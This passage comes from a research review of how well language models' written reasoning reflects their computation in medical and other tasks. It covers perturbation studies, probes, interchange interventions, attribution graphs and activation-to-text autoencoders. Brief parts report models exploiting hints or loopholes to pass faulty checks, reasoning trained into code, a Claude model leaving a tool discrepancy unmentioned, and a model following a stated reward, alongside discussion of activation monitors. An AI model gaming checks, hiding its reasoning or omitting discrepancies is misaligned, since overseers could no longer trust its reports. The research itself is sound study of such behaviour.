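Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest medical study of this kind, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical exam questions and collected about 364,000 responses, including some to non-medical questions. Of their 30 edits, 17 changed the reasoning by cutting it short, deleting or reordering steps, changing a number, inserting a neutral sentence, paraphrasing it or swapping the two sides of an "and". The other 13 changed the question by removing a sentence, adding an irrelevant one, or changing the patient's age or sex, a time, the severity of a condition or whether a symptom was present.

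In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question. The model's new reasoning described the condition as "also known as acute mountain sickness", and the model again chose acetazolamide.

Xu and colleagues call this decoupling, meaning that neither the reasoning nor the answer registers a clinically meaningful change to the question. They measured it on 10,615 changes of age, sex, severity or the presence of a symptom, across 11 models:

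| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning mentioned the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The decoupling rate was 72.9% when a program searched the reasoning for the new wording. This search could miss a change that the model took into account in different words, but the rate was 74.3% when a language model judged the meaning instead.

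An unchanged answer is often correct here. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither thought the edit had clearly changed the right answer. This figure includes questions that at least one clinician found ambiguous. Both judged the answer unchanged in only 60.4% of the questions. About a quarter of the reviewed edits only added an irrelevant sentence, a type of edit that the decoupling rate excludes. Even so, the 72.9% is clearly not an error rate. In the example, acetazolamide may still be the best option, since doctors have also tried it for chronic mountain sickness.

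The missing mentions are more worrying than the unchanged answers, but both can occur when the reasoning is sound. Severity edits were possible for only 14% of the questions and negations for only 10%, so most of the counted edits probably changed the patient's age or sex. Sound reasoning can leave out these details if they don't affect the answer. The mountain sickness example is stronger evidence because the reasoning got the question wrong.

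The edits to the reasoning are closer to the troponin test. Averaged over five kinds of edit, they changed accuracy by 1.7 percentage points or less in 12 of the 14 models. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the text does not drive the answer, but accuracy is a poor measure of that. If an edit turns some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. Their figures for individual answers suggest that this happened:

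| Model | Answers changed, reasoning cut short | Answers changed, step deleted | Answers changed, neutral sentence inserted | Change in accuracy, average of five edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 22% | 15% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 16% | −0.7 points |
| Med42-8B | 23% | 12% | 5% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 5% | 1% | −1.2 points |

As a control, the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence into the reasoning. Qwen2.5-14B changed its answer in 1% of cases after this edit, compared with 17% when they cut its reasoning short, so the text seems to have mattered for some questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, deleting a step had no more effect than inserting the irrelevant sentence. The real effect of the missing text may be larger, because the models continued from the edited reasoning and could write the missing steps again.

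Xu and colleagues also found that the nine ordinary open models were typically about as accurate when they answered without reasoning. This suggests that the models could recall many of the answers directly, which again makes these questions unlike the box task.

The decoupling rate comes from 11 models with only 7 to 14 billion parameters. The study also included GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, but it stored only their answers, and these three are far behind the best models of late 2026. The rate varied a lot between models. It was 95.9% for BioMistral-7B, which wrote only about 21 words of reasoning, and 50.9% for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

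None of the 17 edits replaced a general rule. One changed a number chosen at random, which could even be the label of a step. The audit therefore did not test whether a stated shortcut matters, though it gives reason to doubt that written reasoning matters much for exam questions. Xu and colleagues also point out that calling a sentence "decorative" is a weaker criticism than calling it "unfaithful", since a sentence that has no effect can still describe the right rule.

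Afolabi and colleagues got a similar result with the three commercial models from their hint experiment. Each reasoning step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on, and the researchers blanked out those words one step at a time. Only about 10% of these edits changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes this as removing reasoning steps, but the researchers edited the question, and the model then reasoned again from the start. The review is still right in its main objection, that removing one item can't show whether it was useless or its content also appears elsewhere, as when a question gives both a kidney disease diagnosis and a raised creatinine.

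### Answers that settle early

A tester can follow the model's confidence in its answer through the reasoning instead of only checking whether the answer changes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, stopped small models after each reasoning step and measured how concentrated their probabilities were on particular answers. They used entropy, which for a yes/no answer is

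−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of "yes". It is 1 when the model is undecided at 50% and only 0.19 when one answer has a probability of 97%.

One study compared reasoning on mathematics and programming problems where the model got the answer right, or passed a faulty check, only by exploiting a hint or a loophole with reasoning where it succeeded without one. Confidence tended to be high from the start when the model exploited a hint or loophole, and otherwise rose gradually. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the measure ranked a hint-based solution above a genuine one 78% of the time when the prompt stated the answer openly, and 87% of the time when training had taught the model to exploit a hidden pattern. On programming problems, the figures were 64% and 77%.

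This finding and the gradual effect that Macar and colleagues found can both be true, because a hint can settle the answer early and still bias one sentence after another. The experiments also differed in method. Macar and colleagues removed the hint before measuring, so it could have an influence only through the text, while Zhang and colleagues left it in the prompt.

Suppose the model already gives "heart attack" a probability of 95% for the kidney patient before it writes anything about troponin. This early confidence suggests that the written reasoning, including the sentence stating the shortcut, had little effect on the answer, but it doesn't show which rule produced the answer. A model with the cardiologists' rule could be just as sure about patient A from the start, because the record contains everything it needs. A tester has to identify the rule in some other way.

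### Reasoning with irrelevant content

A model may need to write something before it answers, even if the content doesn't matter. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write about an unrelated problem before answering the original one. For example, it wrote about calendar dates before answering a question about a string of ones and zeros. The model could still answer correctly, although accuracy was hard to preserve. Lanham and colleagues had found that replacing written reasoning with dots did not help their model, but that model had not been trained in this way.

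The researchers also trained one version to write in a code and another to justify an answer given in the prompt. They then compared three edits, which should affect each kind of reasoning differently:

| Reasoning | Text removed | Text paraphrased | Irrelevant text substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Answer becomes less likely | Little change | Answer becomes less likely |
| Irrelevant, but the model needs to write something | Answer becomes less likely | Little change | Little change |
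| In code | Answer becomes less likely | Answer becomes less likely | Answer becomes less likely |
| Justifies an answer already given | Little change | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

The results mostly matched these expectations, though some signals faded or appeared only late in training. The troponin test needs the same comparison. If deleting all the reasoning changes the answer, the tester should also try replacing it with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated problem. If that restores "heart attack", the answer depended on the presence of some written reasoning rather than on the shortcut.

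The scores need care when the model is nearly certain. For removal and substitution, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues calculate

(ln *p* − ln *q*) / −(ln *p* + ln *q*),

where *p* is the probability of the original answer after the original text and *q* its probability after the edit. A score near 0 means the edit made little difference, and a score near 1 means the model depended heavily on the text. If the probability of "heart attack" falls from 90% to 2%, the score is 0.95. But a fall from 99% to 90% scores 0.83, even though the model would give the same answer almost every time. A tester should therefore report the two probabilities along with the score.

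## Looking for the rule inside the network

Editing the written reasoning can show that a sentence affects the answer, but it doesn't show what the network computes. To find that out, researchers look at the network's activations, the numbers it produces while it processes a text. Activations change with the text, unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training. Each layer computes a list of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 activations per token, so a 500-token prompt produces about 66 million activations, not counting the intermediate steps within each layer.

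Activations matter because two mechanisms can give the same answers. The hypothetical model that copies the closest patient switches to "heart attack" at 26.5 ng/L and the shortcut switches at 20, so they give different answers for a patient at 24. If the prompt also included a patient at 19 without a heart attack and one at 21 with a heart attack, both would switch at 20 and give the same answer at any new troponin level. Removing those two patients from the prompt would make their answers differ again.

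### Probes

A probe is a small statistical model that tries to read one fact from the activations. To look for "troponin is above the limit", a researcher could run the model on several hundred invented patients, save the activations at one layer and one token, and fit

P(above the limit) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights the probe learns, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. If the probe classifies new patients correctly, the activations contain the information.

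A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses that information. It would also do little to distinguish the two rules about troponin. Both the cardiologists' definition and the shortcut depend on whether the level is above the limit, so a probe should succeed on a model that uses either one.

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, a study of gender stereotypes by Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), shows the gap between information being present in a model and the model using it. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and "cannot be determined", which was always correct. They trained probes to predict which answer the model would choose, using four layers from each model: two that paid a lot of attention to the stereotypical or anti-stereotypical words, one that paid little, and one chosen at random. The probes did well in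 both high-attention and low-attention layers, and failed only in some of the earliest ones.

Pearman and colleagues conclude that biased information is present throughout the network and that written reasoning changes it only superficially. The first conclusion is well supported, but probes alone can't establish the second.

They also had to discard some near-perfect results. One model chose "cannot be determined" for almost every question on two of the tests, so a probe could score highly by always predicting that answer.

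### Copying a value from one patient to another

An interchange intervention changes a value partway through the model's computation to test whether the model uses it. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies part of the activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as a proposed rule predicts.

Suppose a researcher has found where the model seems to store whether a patient's troponin is "above the limit". The kidney patient has a steady troponin of 80. A second patient is dizzy, with healthy kidneys, an unchanged ECG and a steady troponin of 8. (Both patients are illustrative.) The researcher runs the model on the kidney patient and saves the stored value, "yes". The researcher then runs it on the dizzy patient, replaces the stored "no" with that "yes", and lets the model finish.

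The prompt still gives the dizzy patient's troponin as 8, but if the model uses the shortcut, its answer should change to "heart attack", because the shortcut depends only on the stored value. If the model uses the guideline rule, its answer should stay "no heart attack", because the level is steady and there is no sign of ischaemia.

An unchanged answer would be ambiguous, since the researcher might simply have copied the wrong numbers. A patient for whom both rules predict a change can rule this out:

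| Patient whose run the researcher edits (illustrative) | Value copied in | Answer under the shortcut | Answer under the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dizzy, troponin steady at 8, no sign of ischaemia | "Above the limit" | Changes to heart attack | Stays no heart attack |
| Kidney disease, troponin steady at 80, no sign of ischaemia | "Not above the limit" | Changes to no heart attack | Stays no heart attack |
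| Chest pain, new ischaemic ECG changes, troponin rising from 8 to 15 | "Above the limit" | Changes to heart attack | Changes to heart attack |

The copied numbers might also encode something else about the kidney patient, such as the kidney disease. As a control, the researcher can copy the same part of the activations from a kidney patient with a normal troponin. This should not change the model's answer for the dizzy patient.

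A more basic worry is that the edited run is unnatural. The network has read "8 ng/L" but now holds the value "above the limit", a combination it would never produce by itself, much like a test case that describes an impossible patient. Copying the value from a real run keeps each part realistic, but the model's response to the combination may still be poor evidence of how it treats real patients.

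### How Alpaca checks a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to a troponin threshold in *Interpretability at Scale*. They asked Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right. Four methods would solve the task perfectly, so right answers alone could not show which one it used.

Two of the four methods compare the price with the limits of the range. In the simpler one, the network stores whether the price is above the lower limit and works out the rest at the end. In the other, it stores a separate yes or no for each limit. In the third method, the network finds the midpoint of the range and checks whether the price is close enough to it. In the fourth, it stores the whole range as a single item and compares the price with that.

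An interchange can test the first method with two prompts, one asking whether $1.00 is between $2.00 and $6.00, and the other whether $4.00 is between $3.00 and $8.00. Only the second price is above its lower limit. If Alpaca uses the first method, it should say yes to the first prompt when the researchers copy "above the lower limit" into that run from the second, even though $1.00 is outside the range.

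Wu and colleagues did not know in advance where Alpaca stored such values, which might be spread over many activations. They therefore trained a program to search for the combination of activations that made the interchanges work best. Their score was the share of interchanges after which Alpaca's answer matched the method's prediction:

| Proposed method | Best score | Approximate score with a random choice of activations |
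|---|---:|---:|
| Checks the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Checks both limits | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Distance from the midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole range as one item | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca thus seems to check the limits. The two successful accounts don't conflict, because one is a less detailed version of the other, but they show that more than one account can succeed. Wu and colleagues write that a perfect score would identify a correct account of the network, though perhaps not the only one. The network might also use a method that scores poorly, because the search can miss values that the network stores in a complicated way. Researchers can test only the methods they have thought of.

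A flexible search might also find structure that isn't there. When the researchers applied it to a network with random weights, it scored up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. That apparent structure scored 0% in every follow-up check. The structure they had found in Alpaca still scored 0.95 on a price range that the search had not seen, and 0.83 both after they added irrelevant text to the prompt and after they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

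A further test used 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, and the score for checking both limits was still 0.71. Alpaca apparently used much the same method when it failed, which makes many of its errors look more like slips than signs of a different rule.

The experiment differs importantly from the troponin case because the prompt told Alpaca the rule and both limits, whereas a model that reads six solved patients has to infer them.

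### Carrying the examples over as a vector

Research on function vectors studies that inference more directly. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents the task a model has inferred from few-shot examples. Researchers build one by running the model on many few-shot prompts for the same task and averaging the output of certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In experiments, adding the vector to the model's activations in a run without examples was often enough to make it do simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word.

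A similar test could show whether the troponin examples teach the shortcut. The researcher would need many sets of six patients with the same flaw as the original set, in which every patient with high troponin is having a heart attack, and would build a vector from prompts containing these sets. Suppose the model, given no examples, correctly rules out a heart attack in the kidney patient but answers "heart attack" once the vector is added. Then something it took from the examples caused the error. A second vector, built from prompts that include a kidney patient with a steady troponin and no heart attack, should cause this error less often.

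The researcher could not tell from the vector alone whether it contains the shortcut or just a general tendency to diagnose heart attacks. They would have to add the vector while the model diagnoses several patients and look at the pattern of answers, as in an ordinary behavioural test.

### Irrelevant details in physics problems

In *Confidence Without Cause* (November 2026), Mishra, Sharma and Kumar combined a probe with an intervention to look for shortcuts in newer, though still small, models. They wrote 155 sets of four physics problems. The problems in each set differed only in a detail that could not affect the answer, which they proved for every set with an algebra program. One problem is to calculate the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and its text also mentions the floor area of the laboratory.

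Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, whether the floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the probability it assigned to this answer was almost three times as high with the smallest floor as with the largest. Mishra and colleagues counted a set as sensitive if changing the detail cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen was sensitive on 50% of the 140 sets in the main test and Llama-3.1-8B on 23%. The largest effects came from numbers close to the answer. In one problem with an answer of 6.928 newton-metres, mentioning a torque of 6.9 in a separate system cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of more than 20,000.

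They then trained a probe to predict from Qwen's activations, before it wrote anything, whether a set was sensitive. Given one sensitive set and one stable set, the predictors ranked the sensitive one higher this often:

| Predictor | Correct rankings |
|---|---:|
| Probe on the activations | 76.0% |
| Qwen's uncertainty about its next token | 72.7% |
| Words in the problem | 65.1% |
| Qwen's written reasoning | 59.9% |
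| Guessing | 50% |

The written reasoning gave little warning, which counts against relying on the text alone. But the probe's lead over the much simpler uncertainty measure could easily be chance, since the interval for the difference is −7 to +14 points. A probe trained only to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly scored just as high, at 76.6%, so the main probe may partly be detecting that a problem is hard. Removing that part lowered the main probe's score only to 73.8%. The study could not establish that the probe works on areas of physics missing from its training data.

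Mishra and colleagues got a clearer result by disabling four attention heads in one layer of Qwen. On 20 strongly sensitive sets, this eliminated the drop in probability. Random changes of the same size in the same place removed only 2% of it. Qwen's accuracy on 40 other sets barely changed, from 70.0% to 71.3%, so disabling the heads had not simply damaged the model.

On average, though, disabling the heads removed 187% of the drop, so Qwen became more confident in the right answer when the distracting number was present, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary run. The result is good evidence that the heads contribute to the effect, but it doesn't show that they contain a rule about distracting numbers, or what Qwen would do without such a rule.

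An algebra program can prove that floor area doesn't affect kinetic energy. A similar medical study would need doctors to label the cases, because no program can prove which exceptions a diagnosis needs.

### Tracing a single answer

An interchange intervention requires a proposed rule, but an attribution graph can help when nobody has one. Researchers first train another model to break the activations down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea such as "ends in 92". They then estimate how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer. The graph shows the paths from the prompt to one particular answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed these graphs on an 18-layer model, and a companion study used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

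The companion study with the trigonometry case also includes a medical one. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain in the upper abdomen and raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed that features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active as an intermediate step towards this answer, although the prompt never named the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a symptom that fitted a different diagnosis.

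The model had therefore reached a diagnosis internally and used it. That doesn't show whether it has a sound rule about liver enzymes. A path from "raised liver enzymes" to "pre-eclampsia" is reasonable in a patient who also has high blood pressure, just as a path from "high troponin" to "heart attack" is reasonable for patient A. The troponin shortcut would show up in the graph for the kidney patient, where the path to "heart attack" should be weaker than one from "steady level" or "kidney disease" to "chronic injury".

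Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a graph in which two paths compete like this. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. Claude had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and the "ends in 91" feature had become active while Claude was reading the question.

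A graph covers only one answer to one prompt, so a researcher would need graphs for many patients to show that a model applies the shortcut in general. The features are also only approximations, and an important one may be missing.

### Turning activations into text

The attribution graph in the arithmetic case confirmed a suspicion that came from a newer method. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation list into a short description in words. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the list. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

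1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can help trace an odd behaviour to its source. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, as if it were the user's real language. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. For the troponin prompt, a similar clue would be descriptions that mention heart attacks as soon as the model reads the troponin value, before it reaches the second sample or the ECG.

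Researchers can also edit a description, turn both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's activations as it runs. In one test, Claude had to complete a rhyme and normally ended it with "rabbit". Replacing the description's references to rabbits with references to mice made Claude end with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange. In another test, Claude was asked for an odd number but told that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common. This is stronger evidence because the edit didn't include the answer.

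The method's main weakness is that the descriptions often contain false claims. Some quote sentences or name a historical text that are not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims which recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the prompt, because there is no way to look up whether a claim about the model's thinking is true.

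This is a particular problem for the troponin shortcut. The model that writes the descriptions starts with everything the original model has learned, including any association between troponin and heart attacks. If it writes "elevated troponin, suggests heart attack", that association may come from the describing model rather than the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the describing model could infer more than the activations contain, and they recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and testing those by other means. One such test would be an interchange intervention on the kidney patient's case.

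Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for a simpler tool, a "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In these results, it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. The list could show that "heart attack" is present early on, but not which finding led to it.

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises this kind of work over a complete account of how networks compute. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team needs tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better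 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by turning activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Who can look inside

All of these methods require access to a model's activations, which companies do not give customers of their closed models. Afolabi and colleagues had to test ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini using only their inputs and outputs, and a hospital that uses one of these models would have to do the same. The hospital could instead study a model with public weights, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code along with trained versions for several such models. But a mechanism found in one model may not exist in another. When Mishra and colleagues tried the same approach on Llama and a DeepSeek model, disabling attention heads had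 no reliable effect at the places they tested.

Compute is another obstacle to using a natural language autoencoder, which generates about 500 tokens for every token it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. The troponin prompt is short enough to avoid this problem, and a probe takes very little compute to run.

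None of these studies traced a biomarker shortcut that a model had learned from few-shot examples. Alpaca compared a number with limits stated in the prompt rather than learned from examples, and the pre-eclampsia case involved a blood test but no solved examples. A researcher with an open model could combine the two. The researcher would first confirm from the model's answers that it applies the shortcut to kidney patients, then copy "above the limit" into the dizzy patient's run, both with and without the six solved cases in the prompt. If the answer changed to "heart attack" only with the six cases present, the examples would have taught the model to treat a high troponin as sufficient.
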